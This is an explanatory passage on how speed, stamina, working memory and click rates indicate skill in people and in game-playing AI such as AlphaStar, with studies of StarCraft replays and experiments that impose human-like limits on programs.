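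Researchers disagree about what the decline measures. The OECD, which runs PISA, reasons that students' knowledge stays constant during the test while their effort can vary, so it attributes any fall in performance to reduced effort. But a tired student may try as hard as before and still make more mistakes. PISA also has no consequences for the students who take it, so some of them may stop caring, which they might not do in an entrance exam. The decline is also related to ability. In Italian test data, students' earlier mathematics grades predicted how well they started and had a substantial effect on how much they declined. The decline is therefore not a pure measure of stamina or character, and subtracting it from students' results does not leave a pure measure of ability.

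Tiredness that builds up before a test can lower scores. Pacific Standard's *Test Scores Drop as the School Day Drags on* describes a Danish study in which scores fell slightly for each hour later in the school day that the test was given, though students presumably knew as much as they had in the morning.

How well stamina indicates ability depends on who is being compared. Measures of the effort that students put into the PISA test and its questionnaire account for about a third of the differences in scores between countries, but for only a small part of the differences between students in the same country. An employer comparing two applicants from the same school would learn little from these measures. Stamina may be a more useful indicator for skills that require long concentration, such as proofreading, because it is part of the skill.

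### Two estimates for working memory

Scientific American's *Working Memory and Fluid Reasoning* describes a 1990 study in which Patrick Kyllonen and Raymond Christal tested large groups of American Air Force recruits. In one task, a computer briefly displayed three letters, and the recruits had to perform simple operations on them in their heads. Across four samples, working memory and reasoning correlated at between 0.80 and 0.90. The claim that reasoning is little more than working memory goes back to this study.

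The much lower average of 0.48 mentioned earlier comes from Phillip Ackerman, Margaret Beier and Michael Boyle, who published it fifteen years later, and the figure of 0.85 comes from critics who reanalysed their data. Most of the disagreement is about statistics. Any single test measures the ability it is meant for only in part. The rest of the score comes from luck and from skills peculiar to that test, such as familiarity with the alphabet. If a and b are the shares of the variance in two tests that reflect the abilities of interest, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between the abilities themselves, the correlation between the tests is

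r = ρ × √(a × b)

Kyllonen and Christal gave their recruits 15 reasoning tests and six working-memory tests, and estimated ρ from what the tests of each kind had in common. Ackerman's team mostly averaged correlations between actual scores, which are estimates of r. The critics' 0.85 is an estimate of ρ, and it is compatible with the team's figure of about 0.48 if roughly 56% of the variance in each test reflects the ability in question, since 0.85 × 0.56 is about 0.48. The correlation between a single pair of tests can be lower, and studies that compared one matrix test with one working-memory task have found 0.24 and 0.32.

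The choice of tests matters too. Another review, which Hagemann and colleagues summarise, included only 14 data sets, all of which focused on reasoning about new problems and used the more elaborate statistics. Its results averaged 0.72 and ranged from 0.41 to 1.00. Both kinds of test involved some arithmetic, which probably raised Kyllonen and Christal's figures somewhat.

The higher figures are relevant to a theory of intelligence, but the lower ones apply when using a single memory score to predict how well someone reasons. Of two people, the one with the better memory score is the better reasoner about 66% of the time if the correlation is 0.48, and 82% of the time if it is 0.85.

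Simple storage appears to be the less informative part of working memory. Intelligence tests often include both forward and backward digit spans. In research that Hagemann and colleagues review, the backward version is almost twice as closely related to intelligence, probably because people have to rearrange the digits as well as hold them. In another study, tests of pure short-term storage did not improve the prediction of reasoning once the researchers had accounted for working memory. Hagemann's experiment is consistent with this: secondary tasks that mainly occupied storage, such as counting from one to four over and over, did not lower the matrix scores. This matters when AI systems take memory tests, because a computer's perfect recall of a list resembles the part of human working memory that predicts least.

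### What correlations leave open about cause

None of these correlations shows that speed, stamina or working memory makes people more able. Ability could instead improve these traits. Experts in mental calculation generally have digit spans two or three times the normal length, which William Chase and Anders Ericsson regarded as a side effect of the experts' skill.

A third factor, such as genes, could also raise both speed and intelligence. Sheppard and Vernon's review included studies of relatives, in which much of the correlation between speed and intelligence came from shared genetic influences. Speed would be a bottleneck only if these genes improved reasoning by making nerves faster, but they might instead affect speed and reasoning separately.

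An experiment can separate these possibilities by changing only speed. Schubert, Hagemann and colleagues (2018), in *Faster, but not smarter*, did this with nicotine absorbed through the skin, as detailed in the conference abstract *Faster equals smarter?*. Each of 47 people took part once with nicotine and once with a placebo, and neither they nor the experimenters knew which was which. Nicotine made them quicker at deciding whether a digit had been in a list they had just seen, and an electrical brain response connected with the task also came earlier. Nicotine had no significant effect on their intelligence test scores. The researchers concluded that speed does not produce intelligence, and that structural properties of the brain probably affect both.

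The data don't support so strong a conclusion. Nicotine accounted for an estimated 8% of the variance in reaction times and 5% of the variance in test scores, though the second effect was not significant at the usual 0.05 threshold (p = 0.078). The expected effect was also small. If nicotine made people faster by a third of a standard deviation, and the correlation of 0.45 between speed and intelligence scores were entirely causal, scores would rise by 0.15 standard deviations, or about two IQ points. An experiment with 47 people could easily miss that. An older experiment, *Smoking and Raven IQ*, found higher scores on a matrix test in sessions when participants smoked, but people know whether they are smoking, and regular smokers may do badly when they have to go without. The nicotine experiment is better evidence, and it makes a large effect of speed unlikely but doesn't rule out a small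 one.

### Training one student's digit span

The clearest case of an indicator rising without the ability is Steve Faloon, an undergraduate at Carnegie Mellon University whom Chase and Ericsson recruited in the late 1970s. In Nautilus' *Not All Practice Makes Perfect*, Ericsson describes him as about as typical a student as they could have hoped to find. Chase and Ericsson read him lists of digits, had him repeat them, and asked how he had done it.

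Faloon began with a normal span of 7 digits. Chase and Ericsson (1979) reported that he reached 38 after about six months and 70 a year later. *Acquisition of a Memory Skill* (Ericsson, Chase and Faloon, 1980) reports that he could repeat 79 after more than 230 hours of practice. He did as well as lifelong memory experts on other memory tests with digits.

Faloon was a long-distance runner, and he had learned to hear groups of digits as running times. The digits 3, 5, 9 and 2 could become 3 minutes 59.2 seconds, a very good time for a mile. He then had to remember one familiar thing instead of four arbitrary ones, and he worked out a system for recalling the groups in order. His working memory had not grown, and when the researchers gave him letters instead of digits, his span went back to about six.

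Others have repeated the student's feat, so it was not unique to one person. *Mnemonic training for the acquisition of skilled digit memory* describes two people, aged 19 and 23, who also started with average spans and learned to reproduce lists of 80 to 90 digits. Their trainers based the programme on Chase and Ericsson's account of how such a skill works.

A long digit span therefore indicates different things in different people. In someone who has never practised, it is a fairly good sign of a strong working memory. In Faloon it was a sign of practice with digits. In the mental calculators whom Chase and Ericsson discuss in a later report, it comes from practice at arithmetic, so it indicates a useful skill, though a narrower one than intelligence. Chase and Ericsson also mention expert telegraph operators who had exceeded the ordinary limit in their own field and could write down Morse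 code while lagging 15 to 20 words behind the signal.

A test can also miss exceptional ability. Chao Lu set a world record by reciting 67,890 decimals of pi from memory, yet Hu, Ericsson and colleagues found in *Superior Self-Paced Memorization of Digits in Spite of a Normal Digit Span* that his digit span was normal. He could memorise enormous numbers of digits at his own pace, but the digit-span test read them out quickly.

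Faloon's training spoiled the digit-span test for him, much as coaching spoils an exam, but it also helps to explain why the test is informative for most people. They have no method for getting round the limit on memory and no reason to spend 230 hours finding one. A computer needs no training to get round it. Faloon's case provides little evidence about reasoning, however, because the training aimed at memory for digits and its main results concern memory.

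### Training working memory and testing reasoning

Other researchers have tried to improve reasoning by training working memory, usually with the dual n-back task. People follow two streams of items at once, such as positions on a screen and spoken letters, and report whenever an item matches the one a set number of steps earlier in the same stream. That number increases as they get better.

In the pioneering study, people trained for about 25 minutes a day over 8 to 19 days. They improved on digit span and on matrix problems, and those who trained longer gained more on the matrix problems. But the comparison groups did no training. People who have spent weeks on a brain exercise may expect to do better and try harder, which alone could raise their scores.

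Later studies gave the comparison groups something to do. In one that Hagemann and colleagues describe, participants improved by 44% on the training task after 20 days, but on matrix problems and a different memory task they gained no more than people who had practised an easier version. In another, participants improved greatly on the trained task over 20 sessions, but average scores fell on six of eight reasoning measures. *Working Memory Training for Schoolchildren Improves Working Memory, with No Transfer Effects* (Żelechowska, Sarzyńska and Nęcka, 2017) studied 69 children aged 8 to 10, 42 of whom had ten training sessions. The training improved their working memory but not their intelligence scores.

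In 2016 Monica Melby-Lervåg, Thomas Redick and Charles Hulme published the meta-analysis of 87 training studies mentioned earlier. *Working memory training in healthy young adults* reports their finding that training raised adults' nonverbal reasoning scores by 0.10 standard deviations (1.5 IQ points) relative to comparison groups that had also done some activity. The gain was 0.20 relative to groups that had done nothing, which suggests that about half of the apparent benefit in these weaker studies came from expectation or effort.

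Even the smaller figure is probably too high. The five largest effects came from studies with fewer than 20 people per group and only one test of reasoning. In four of them, the untrained comparison group's scores dropped for no obvious reason, and this drop accounted for more of the effect than the trained group's improvement did.

The training studies show that people can raise their scores on working-memory tasks with almost no gain in reasoning. It is doubtful that the training increased their working-memory capacity, so the results are weak evidence about whether capacity affects reasoning. *Is the Link from Working Memory to Analogy Causal?* reports a training experiment with analogies, where there are good theoretical reasons to expect an effect. Working-memory scores rose, but analogical reasoning did not improve. This is some evidence against a strong causal link, although it is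 doubtful that this training increased capacity either.

Overloading working memory, by contrast, makes reasoning worse. The two findings are compatible because a distracting task can reduce capacity within seconds, while nobody has yet shown that a few weeks of practice can increase it much.

Frischkorn and Oberauer (2020) argue that researchers cannot test whether limited capacity holds people back without an intervention, simply by comparing how well memory scores predict success on easy and hard items. If capacity is the limit, one might expect memory scores to predict success best on the hardest items, which require people to keep the most in mind. One problem is that an item almost everyone fails cannot correlate highly with anything, because the answers hardly vary. A weak correlation on hard items might therefore be no evidence about capacity.

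### Recall of chess positions

Chess masters can look at a position for a few seconds and then rebuild most of it from memory. In 1973 Chase and the psychologist Herbert Simon gave a master, a strong amateur and a beginner five seconds to look at a position from a real game, with around two dozen pieces on the board. The master put about 16 pieces back correctly, the amateur 8 and the beginner 4, so the stronger players recalled more.

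Chase and Simon then placed the pieces at random. The master's advantage disappeared, and all three players remembered only a few pieces, so the master's memory was evidently no better in general. He recognised familiar groups, such as a castled king behind its pawns, and could remember each group as a single item. He had learned these groups through years of playing and studying chess, which is why recall is a good indicator of chess skill in people, even though remembering a position is a different task from finding a good move in it.

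A phone can photograph a chessboard and reproduce the position of every piece, but it cannot play chess. A chess program also stores the position perfectly, because it uses only one entry for each of the 64 squares. This is true both of a program that moves at random and of one that beats the world champion. In people, a gap between recall of real and random positions is a sign of chess knowledge. Both programs would recall both kinds of position perfectly, so adding random positions to the test would not help tell them apart.

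## Action counts in the game records of StarCraft players and AlphaStar

Researchers can study StarCraft II players through ordinary games, whereas Chase and Simon had to test players at a board. StarCraft II saves each game as a replay, a file that lists every command and when the player gave it. Researchers can use replays to find which habits correlate with skill in people and to compare professionals with an AI system command by command.

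### Comparing players at seven levels

Thompson and colleagues collected one replay from each of 3,360 players. Blizzard, the game's publisher, divides players into leagues by ability. At the time, Bronze, Silver, Gold and Platinum each contained 20% of players, Diamond 18% and Masters the top 2%. Volunteers from these six leagues supplied 3,305 of the replays. The other 55 came from professionals' games in a major tournament, which the researchers added as a seventh level.

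The 15 variables calculated from each replay included actions per minute (APM), the number of workers the player produced per minute and how much of the map the player looked at. Three of the variables concerned hotkeys. A player can assign a set of units, called a control group, to a number key and then select the whole set by pressing that key instead of finding the units with the mouse.

Four more variables describe perception-action cycles. A cycle begins when the player's view settles on a new part of the map, includes at least one action there, and ends when the view moves elsewhere. Bronze players typically take about five seconds per cycle and perform slightly more than four actions. Professionals perform a similar number in about half the time. Action latency, the time from the start of a cycle to its first action, averaged 0.72 seconds. It resembles reaction time in a laboratory,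 except that nobody tells the player what to respond to.

To find which variables mattered, Thompson's team trained classifiers to tell players of two leagues apart, each using all 15 variables. They then shuffled the values of one variable among the players and checked how much worse the classifier did. They repeated this 25 times on random parts of the data, and included a column of random numbers to see how important a useless variable could look by chance. Neighbouring leagues overlapped too much for this to work well, so they compared leagues two steps apart.

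| Leagues compared | Correctly classified | Correct if always guessing the larger league | Rank of action latency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bronze and Gold | 82% | 78% | 2 |
| Silver and Platinum | 78% | 70% | 1 |
| Gold and Diamond | 79% | 59% | 1 |
| Platinum and Masters | 81% | 57% | 1 |
| Diamond and professional | 97% | 94% | 4 |

The 97% accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because only 55 of the 861 players in that comparison were professionals, and calling everyone a Diamond player would be right 94% of the time. The classifier made about half as many errors as that baseline. Between Bronze and Gold, it made only a fifth fewer errors than the equivalent baseline, so even 15 variables together are a poor guide to which of two weak players is better.

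Action latency was clearly the best indicator in the middle leagues. Between Diamond players and professionals, APM was more important than action latency in all 25 runs, and the frequencies of assigning and selecting control groups with hotkeys also ranked above it. In a direct comparison of Bronze players with professionals, like those in many studies of expertise, hotkey selection came second, well ahead of action latency. But it had been less important than action latency in all four comparisons among the lower leagues. Someone who had studied only beginners and professionals would have overrated hotkeys as a sign of skill for most players.

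Worker production helped to distinguish players in the lower leagues from one another, but not Diamond players from professionals. Thompson's team think players have learned to produce workers almost without attention by the time they reach Diamond. For a similar reason, click rate in the toy model stops predicting skill once everyone is fast enough.

The study is observational, so it cannot show that shorter latency causes players to win. It includes only one game per player, which gives little information about how much each person varies. The professionals' games came from a tournament and the others from ordinary online play, so some of the difference in APM could reflect the setting. When two variables carry much the same information, shuffling one barely reduces the classifier's accuracy, so a low-ranked variable may still correlate strongly with skill.

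In *Association between real-time strategy video game learning outcomes*, Lewandowska, Jakubowska and colleagues (2022) trained 22 people with little or no experience of such games for about 30 hours. Their actions per minute (APM) and hotkey use rose steadily, so these measures are not linked with skill only because quick people take up the game and stay with it. The researchers add that APM indicates a player's skill only to a certain extent.

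Thompson, O'Camb and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness of performance during domain change in an esport*, analysed 81,655 games by 107 players. They measured skill by action latency, which they converted into leagues. A thousand games of experience was associated with an improvement of about 1.3 leagues on this measure, but we cannot tell from their data whether players who became quicker also won more.

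The same measure probably misses some of the skill players lose when they change race. Each player chooses one of three races, which have different units and buildings and need different strategies. Players who switched from their usual race lost only about a quarter of a league by this measure. Their speed probably carried over, but it seems unlikely that they knew the other race's strategies almost as well as their own.

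### Why needless clicks go along with skill

Nobody knows exactly why professionals perform so many spam actions. Korzekwa suggests that, besides warming up the fingers, switching between control groups could help players watch two things at once or keep them busy during the slow opening of a game. He more than doubled his own APM with spam and saw no clear benefit, but he compared only two matches and describes himself as a weak player.

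Better players spam faster, so spam does not weaken the link between APM and skill as it would if everyone spammed equally fast. *Classic motor chunking theory fails to account for behavioural diversity and speed* looked at players who moved the view and then right-clicked repeatedly. Each click usually overrides the one before, so most achieve nothing. The time between these clicks fell as skill rose across the six lower levels. League accounted for about 11% of the variance in the speed of these clicks, compared with 48% for actions in general, though the larger figure also includes the highest levels. In people, the speed of needless clicking is therefore a weaker sign of skill than the speed of play as a whole.

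That study was mainly meant to test a popular explanation of how experts become so fast, which is that they drill certain sequences of actions until they can perform each one as a single unit. Average time per action fell from 1,019 milliseconds at the lowest skill level to 234 at the highest, or from about 59 actions per minute to 256. But common sequences made up around 20% of actions at every level, and they saved no time overall. Experts were faster at everything, including things that professionals have no reason to practise, so their needless speed looks like a by-product of long practice.

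It is less clear whether the players' hands or their decisions limit how fast they act. *Analysis of player's in-game performance vs rating* (2013) found that action rate was also strongly correlated with skill in another game, Heroes of Newerth, and suggests that weaker players act less because they have to think more. A former semi-professional StarCraft player made a similar argument in reply to Korzekwa. Professionals' spam shows that they can press keys much faster than they do in a battle, so the player thinks that the time they need to work out the right move must limit them.

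This fits the finding that action latency, which includes the time taken to see and decide, was more informative than APM in the middle leagues. But alternating between two keys is much easier than clicking on a particular unit in a moving crowd, so a player who spams quickly may still be limited by their hands in combat. Players are probably limited both by their hands and by how fast they see and decide, and a program can lack both limits.

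APM also varies for reasons that have little to do with skill. According to *Carefully Structured Compression*, Zerg players have a higher APM than players of the other two races. Korzekwa examined ten seconds in which Serral, a leading professional, reached 600 APM, and found that about a third of the actions came from holding down a key that repeated the same production order. With altered computer settings, a held key can issue more than 100 commands a second, or over 6,000 APM, so a person can issue some commands much faster than by pressing the key each time.

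### AlphaStar's matches against TLO and MaNa

AlphaStar first learned by imitating records of human games, then improved by playing against other versions of itself. On 12 December 2018 it won all five matches against Dario Wünsch, a professional known as TLO. A week later, after further training, it beat Grzegorz Komincz, known as MaNa, by the same score. The win over MaNa was more impressive because all the matches used the Protoss race. MaNa specialised in Protoss and was one of its ten strongest players, while TLO normally played Zerg.

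DeepMind's January 2019 announcement, *AlphaStar*, gave average actions per minute (APM) as 277 for AlphaStar, 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO. AlphaStar had the lowest average but won all ten matches, so it seemed that it could not have won by clicking faster. The averages were a poor guide to skill even between the two people, since TLO was the weaker Protoss player. Five days later, DeepMind added a note explaining that TLO's rapid-fire hotkeys had inflated his count and acknowledging that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's.

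DeepMind concluded that AlphaStar had won through better decisions, not its click rate, reactions or interface. During the ten matches, AlphaStar could observe all visible units on the map at once. DeepMind then trained a version that had to move a view around as people do, and it became almost as strong in internal tests. This is good evidence that the wide view was not essential, but it does not show whether click rate mattered, because DeepMind compared two ways of seeing the game rather than two click rates.

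A prototype of the new version lost to MaNa in a live match on 24 January 2019, after MaNa found a way to exploit how poorly it managed its units. Korzekwa thinks the main reasons were the restricted view and the shorter training, though the earlier versions may have had the same weakness. Since several things had changed at once, the match does not show which mattered most.

The ten December matches also show that a human indicator can be hard to apply to a machine. Nobody can calculate AlphaStar's action latency in the usual way, because a perception-action cycle starts when a player moves the view and AlphaStar had no view to move. As a substitute, DeepMind estimated that AlphaStar switched context about 30 times a minute, much like the two professionals. Unlike a person, though, AlphaStar did not lose sight of the previous place when it switched.

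### What the commands did

Korzekwa examined the replays to see what each side used its actions for. In the second match against MaNa, AlphaStar appears to have been the slower player, both on average (180 actions per minute to MaNa's 270) and in each player's fastest five seconds (495 to 615). DeepMind's averages are higher, but they cover more matches, and DeepMind may have counted actions differently.

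MaNa acted fastest early in the game, but those actions were mostly spam from switching between control groups. AlphaStar's fastest play came near the end, in the battle that probably decided the match. It moved its units into MaNa's base in a tight group, concentrated fire on the most vulnerable enemies, and used a special ability to lift others off the ground so they could not fight. These commands needed precise timing, and AlphaStar could not click on the wrong unit by accident.

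A fair comparison required an estimate of how fast people act in combat. Korzekwa examined about ten five-second bursts in each of 15 replays of tournament matches between professionals. Roughly half were the fastest bursts of the match, and the rest came strictly from combat. The professionals often reached 550 to 600 APM outside combat, but their peaks in combat were mostly between 200 and 350, with a few much higher. One player won a match in which the highest combat peak Korzekwa found was only 215.

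AlphaStar's fastest burst was close to 500 APM or higher in every match it won against MaNa. Korzekwa found 14 occasions when it averaged over 400 APM for five seconds in combat, with no spam. A rate of 495 APM is about 41 commands in five seconds, while a professional's typical combat peak of 200 to 350 APM is 17 to 29. AlphaStar was therefore about 1.4 to 2.5 times as fast at its peak, but its average APM over the whole match was only two thirds of MaNa's, which made its advantage look like a handicap.

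Korzekwa acknowledges limits in his method. He found the players by asking StarCraft fans on Reddit whom they considered exceptionally fast, and he judged by eye whether a player was mainly fighting, although he is not an expert on the game. His software sometimes seemed to misplace events by a few seconds, which could cause significant errors with bursts this short. The five-second length was also somewhat arbitrary.

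Some of these problems probably made people look faster than they are. Korzekwa had looked for unusually fast players, and their highest combat peaks often included spam or orders to produce new units. He was not confident that any of them had exceeded 400 to 450 APM in genuine combat commands. The exact size of AlphaStar's lead is uncertain, but the method is unlikely to have created it.

Korzekwa concluded that AlphaStar probably won through speed, but warned that this is harder to establish than many of DeepMind's critics believed. MaNa also attributed his defeat to AlphaStar's mechanics, and thought its worst fault was that it kept relying on basic units. Strategy may have mattered too, since simple programs had controlled dozens of units at inhuman speed for years without beating strong professionals. Measuring how much AlphaStar depended on its speed would require an experiment that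 slows it down, because replays only show how fast it was.

### Why the speed limit was so loose

DeepMind had limited AlphaStar's speed. Oriol Vinyals, one of the project's leaders, gave the limits as 600 actions per minute (APM) over five seconds, 400 over 15 seconds, 320 over 30 seconds and 300 over a minute. The five-second limit allows 50 actions, and AlphaStar could in principle take all 50 within one second, a rate of 3,000 APM, and then wait. The game's counter also counts some commands more than once, so it could show viewers a higher number than the one DeepMind was limiting.

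Aleksi Pietikäinen, who wrote a widely discussed analysis of the matches, suggested that these limits were generous because AlphaStar had started by imitating people, picked up their habit of spamming needless clicks, and could not unlearn it. Under a strict cap, those clicks would have used up most of its allowance, leaving too few actions to try out tactics and learn from them. In his account, DeepMind therefore had to relax the cap, and AlphaStar learned that it could use the whole allowance for precise commands in a battle.

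Parts of this are well supported. Vinyals confirmed that AlphaStar often spammed, for example by repeating orders to move. *StarCraft II* (2017), an earlier project to train programs on human replays, used all ranked games without filtering them, with an average of 153 APM. AlphaStar's training also penalised it for straying too far from human behaviour, so that it would keep trying strategies it would rarely discover by itself. This penalty could also have preserved the spam.

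Critics of the hypothesis replied that DeepMind should have been able to fix the problem easily, either by penalizing AlphaStar slightly for every click or by removing useless clicks from the replays before training. The penalty does seem simple. Cleaning the replays may be harder, because Korzekwa found it surprisingly difficult to separate necessary actions from needless ones, though he worked by hand and DeepMind could have used software.

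Another objection is that an action cannot be both spam and an advantage. If AlphaStar's fast bursts were spam, the high count made it look more powerful than it was, and if they were useful, the spam habit does not explain them. Pietikäinen's account can be right only if the cap was loose because of spam early in training and stayed loose after AlphaStar had learned to use the actions well. That is possible, but no one can confirm it from replays of the finished program.

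A simpler explanation is that DeepMind copied AlphaStar's limits from human APM, which includes spam. Vinyals said that the limits came from human statistics and that the team had consulted TLO and Blizzard. The limit of 600 APM over five seconds is close to the peaks that Korzekwa's professionals reached outside combat. If so, AlphaStar could fight with actions that people mostly use for switching between control groups and repeating orders, even if it had never learned to spam. DeepMind later tightened the cap with advice from professionals.

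### The missing control groups

In July 2019 DeepMind began entering a new version of AlphaStar anonymously in Europe's public online league. People who thought they had played against it published dozens of replays. In the replays that Korzekwa examined, the suspected AlphaStar used no control groups. As far as he knew, nobody plays at a high level without them.

One of these opponents was Lowko, a Dutch player in the Masters league who broadcasts his games. Near the end of a match that Lowko won, he became suspicious because the other player did strange things, such as lifting buildings off the ground for no purpose. He noticed the missing control groups only when he watched the replay. But the accounts that people identified as AlphaStar won about 90 to 95% of their matches early on and reached Grandmaster, the rank for the top 200 players in each region.

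The identification is somewhat circular, since players who knew that AlphaStar didn't use control groups could identify its accounts by their absence. But other odd behavior also suggested that the accounts were AlphaStar's. They blocked themselves into their own bases with buildings and kept using tactics that were clearly failing. It would also be remarkable for a person to reach Grandmaster without control groups.

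Hotkey selection was the second-best variable for telling Bronze players from professionals. Anyone judging AlphaStar's accounts by their low hotkey counts would have taken them for beginners, although they were beating most of their opponents. A high APM can cause the opposite error by making a weak program look strong, as with the bots in Seoul.

People need control groups because selecting units with a mouse is slow and the units they want are often off screen. With a hotkey, a player can select an entire army in one keystroke while looking at something else. Thompson and colleagues regard hotkeys as a way for players to pass some of this work to the game. AlphaStar specified units directly in its commands, so assigning them to a key would have used an action without saving any.

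## Experiments that give game-playing AI human limits

Researchers test whether a program would still win under human limits by imposing one, such as a cap on its actions, a delay, a narrower view or worse aim, and measuring how much worse it plays. If it plays almost as well, good decisions are the more likely explanation for its wins.

Researchers can impose the limit on a finished program or train a new one with the limit from the start. Suppose a program wins 90% of its games at full speed, 50% when slowed down, and 75% after retraining at the lower speed. The drop to 50% measures how much the finished program relied on speed, but part of that drop comes from plans that only work for a fast player, such as attacks that need perfect control. Retraining lets the program find other plans, so the 75% measures what the same training method can achieve at the lower speed. If a program keeps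 winning under the limit without retraining, that is especially good evidence that it makes good decisions, since it has had no chance to adapt.

### Capture the Flag with a worse aim

Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, trained programs to play Capture the Flag in the shooting game Quake III Arena. Two teams try to steal each other's flag and carry it home, and players can shoot opponents to send them back to base. The programs took the screen image as input and acted through a simulated gamepad. They played with and against 40 people experienced in such games. On average, a pair of people captured 16 fewer flags per five-minute game than a pair of programs.

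The programs were also quicker and more accurate. They tried to tag a newly visible opponent after 258 milliseconds on average, compared with 559 for people, and 80% of their attempts succeeded, compared with 48%. People had a sharper picture and finer control, which probably helped them tag distant opponents. Such tags made up about 17% of people's total but only 0.5% of the programs'.

To test how much accuracy mattered, the researchers made the programs' aim less accurate without retraining them, and had them play against a team of scripted bots of middling strength. The programs won less often as their aim got worse. At human accuracy they still won more often than people did, but their average lead in flags was about the same as people's. Good aim therefore explains a considerable part of their advantage, and perhaps all of it when measured in flags instead of wins.

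The researchers also slowed the programs down. A successful tag normally took the programs 233 milliseconds, and raising this to 375 had no effect on how often they won. At 448 milliseconds, their win rate dropped to 85%. The programs therefore had more speed than they needed against these bots, just as the machines in the toy model had spare capacity. People took 627 milliseconds, so these results don't show how the programs would do at human speed.

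Response time was a better sign of skill among the programs than among the people. Stronger programs generally responded faster, while the best fifth of the human players were not significantly faster than the rest. That fifth was only eight people, so the study could easily have missed a difference. Training probably improved the programs' speed and judgement together, so faster programs would tend to be stronger even if speed decided few games.

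After six hours of practice on one fixed map, two professional games testers consistently beat the programs. They mapped the routes the programs usually took and coordinated their own moves to avoid them, exploiting a weakness unrelated to aim or speed. When the map changed with every game, they could not find such a strategy and won only 25% of the time.

### AlphaStar under tighter limits

In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2019), Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues describe the version of AlphaStar that played anonymously online. They argue that StarCraft was designed with human speed in mind, so a program without that limit is really playing a different game. They therefore gave AlphaStar a movable camera and let it see full details only of the area in view. It could take at most 22 non-duplicate actions in any five seconds, less than half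 the 50 that DeepMind had allowed the version that beat MaNa. Duplicates did not count, so repeating orders would no longer use up the allowance.

AlphaStar also had a delay of about 110 milliseconds between an observation and the resulting action. It chose in advance when to observe the game again, on average 370 milliseconds later, and could not respond to anything new until then. If an event falls at a random point in a gap of that length, the average wait is 185 milliseconds, making the total delay about 295 milliseconds. This is close to ordinary human reaction time, although AlphaStar could choose to observe the game more often during a battle.

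Under these limits AlphaStar was rated above 99.8% of the roughly 90,000 ranked players on the European server, leaving about 180 ahead of it. Its rating was 6,275 with Protoss, its best race, while TLO's was 6,336. The earlier version had beaten TLO 5–0 with far looser limits. But TLO was not playing his usual race in that match, and the new version had to play all three races on several maps, so the tighter limits are only one possible explanation for why the new version was less dominant.

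A better comparison is between versions of AlphaStar with the same limits. The version trained only to imitate human games had an average rating of 3,699, higher than 84% of players. After 44 days of training against other versions of itself, AlphaStar averaged about 6,050. The cap on its actions had not changed, so it must have learned to use them better, whether through strategy, control of units in battle, or both.

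The cap of 22 actions in five seconds was less strict than it sounds. DeepMind explains that one AlphaStar action could include selecting units, choosing an ability and picking a target, which the game counts as up to three actions. The cap was therefore equivalent to between 264 and 792 actions per minute (APM). In Korzekwa's replays, professionals' peaks in combat were mostly between 200 and 350 APM, so AlphaStar could in principle still act more than twice as fast as a professional in a decisive fight.

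AlphaStar averaged between 200 and 259 actions per minute (APM) in the online games, depending on the race, compared with 234 to 317 for people. This is weak evidence that it had no advantage in speed because, as in the matches against MaNa, people's averages include spam (redundant actions).

### What happened when DeepMind changed the cap

Vinyals and colleagues tested the cap both with and without retraining. In the test without retraining, the version that imitated people played against itself under different caps, and the chosen cap did not lower its chance of winning. This is unsurprising, because a program that copies people will seldom try to act much faster than they do. The test gives little information about the fully trained version, which had far more opportunity to learn to fight as fast as the cap allowed.

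They also trained new programs with no actions allowed, with 10%, 25%, 50%, 100% and 200% of the chosen cap, and with no cap. They measured the results in Elo, a rating calculated from wins and losses, with a bot that never acts set at 0. The chosen cap scored highest, at 1,540. The setting with no actions scored 0, and the other five scored between 1,145 and 1,536.

Strict caps significantly reduced performance, so speed mattered. But even under the 10% cap, which allows only about 26 of its actions per minute, AlphaStar scored at least 1,145, while the game's strongest built-in bot in the comparison scored 603. A program that slow cannot be winning through rapid clicking, so most of its lead over the bot must come from its decisions, or at least its choice of which few actions to take.

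Looser caps also lowered the score, which surprised the researchers. They suggest that a program with more actions available may spend its training perfecting the control of individual units instead of learning varied strategies. In the toy model, more capacity (B) would then lead to less knowledge (K). If they are right, a high click rate in a program could indicate poor strategy.

This explanation is tentative. The programs trained for a limited time, on one map and with only Protoss, and longer training might have let the faster ones catch up on strategy. Each setting has a single score, so some of the differences could be due to chance. The opponents were also other versions of AlphaStar, and fast control might help more against a person who can't match it, as MaNa found.

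The camera also lowered the win rate against the built-in bot from 96% to 87% in a test with the version of AlphaStar that imitated people. A player with a camera has to divide its attention between different places, which AlphaStar's earlier version never had to learn to do. TLO noticed that when he attacked in several places at once, AlphaStar sometimes missed something.

### Delays in fighting and racing games

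Reaction delays are easier to impose than the limits of a human hand, but their effect depends on how a program handles them. *At Human Speed* (2018) tested delays in Super Smash Bros., a fighting game in which players have to respond to each other's attacks very quickly. It added a fixed delay between a program's choice of an action and that action's effect in the game. The program's performance fell drastically as the delay increased.

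They then added a neural network that predicted the state of the game at the moment the program's action would take effect. With this addition, the program could challenge world-class players despite a human-like delay. Both versions faced the same kind of delay, so the earlier drop in performance was partly due to the program's design. Someone who saw only the first result might have concluded that such programs win almost entirely through fast reactions.

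The result also suggests why a human limit can make an indicator informative. People react slowly and have to anticipate, so a player who is always in the right place probably reads the opponent well. A program with almost no delay can wait for an attack and then respond, so it may appear to anticipate attacks without needing to learn how.

Gran Turismo Sophy, a racing program that Sony AI presented in 2022, was much less affected by delays. According to The Verge Today, it could respond to events in 23 to 30 milliseconds, compared with an estimated 200 to 250 for professional athletes. Its developers also trained versions with delays of 100, 200 and 250 milliseconds, and all three achieved superhuman lap times, so the program did not need fast reactions to achieve them.

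The result probably differs from the fighting game because a bend is in the same place on every lap, so a driver can prepare for it well before reaching it, whereas an opponent in a fight tries to be unpredictable. Lap times may also understate the importance of reactions in a real race, where other cars brake and change direction. Sophy had a stricter limit than people on how often it could change its controls, 10 times a second compared with a theoretical 60 for a person, and human drivers sometimes steered more smoothly at high speed.

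Choosing what delay to impose is also hard. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes OpenAI Five, a program for the team game Dota 2, and treats reaction time as the key measure of human dexterity in the game. The paper notes that reliable data on professionals is scarce and uses a typical human figure of about 250 milliseconds. People in Capture the Flag took more than twice as long to try to tag an opponent, because they also had to recognise and aim at the target. StarCraft players' action latency was even longer. A program with a 250-millisecond delay can still be much faster than people if it recognises and aims at targets almost instantly.

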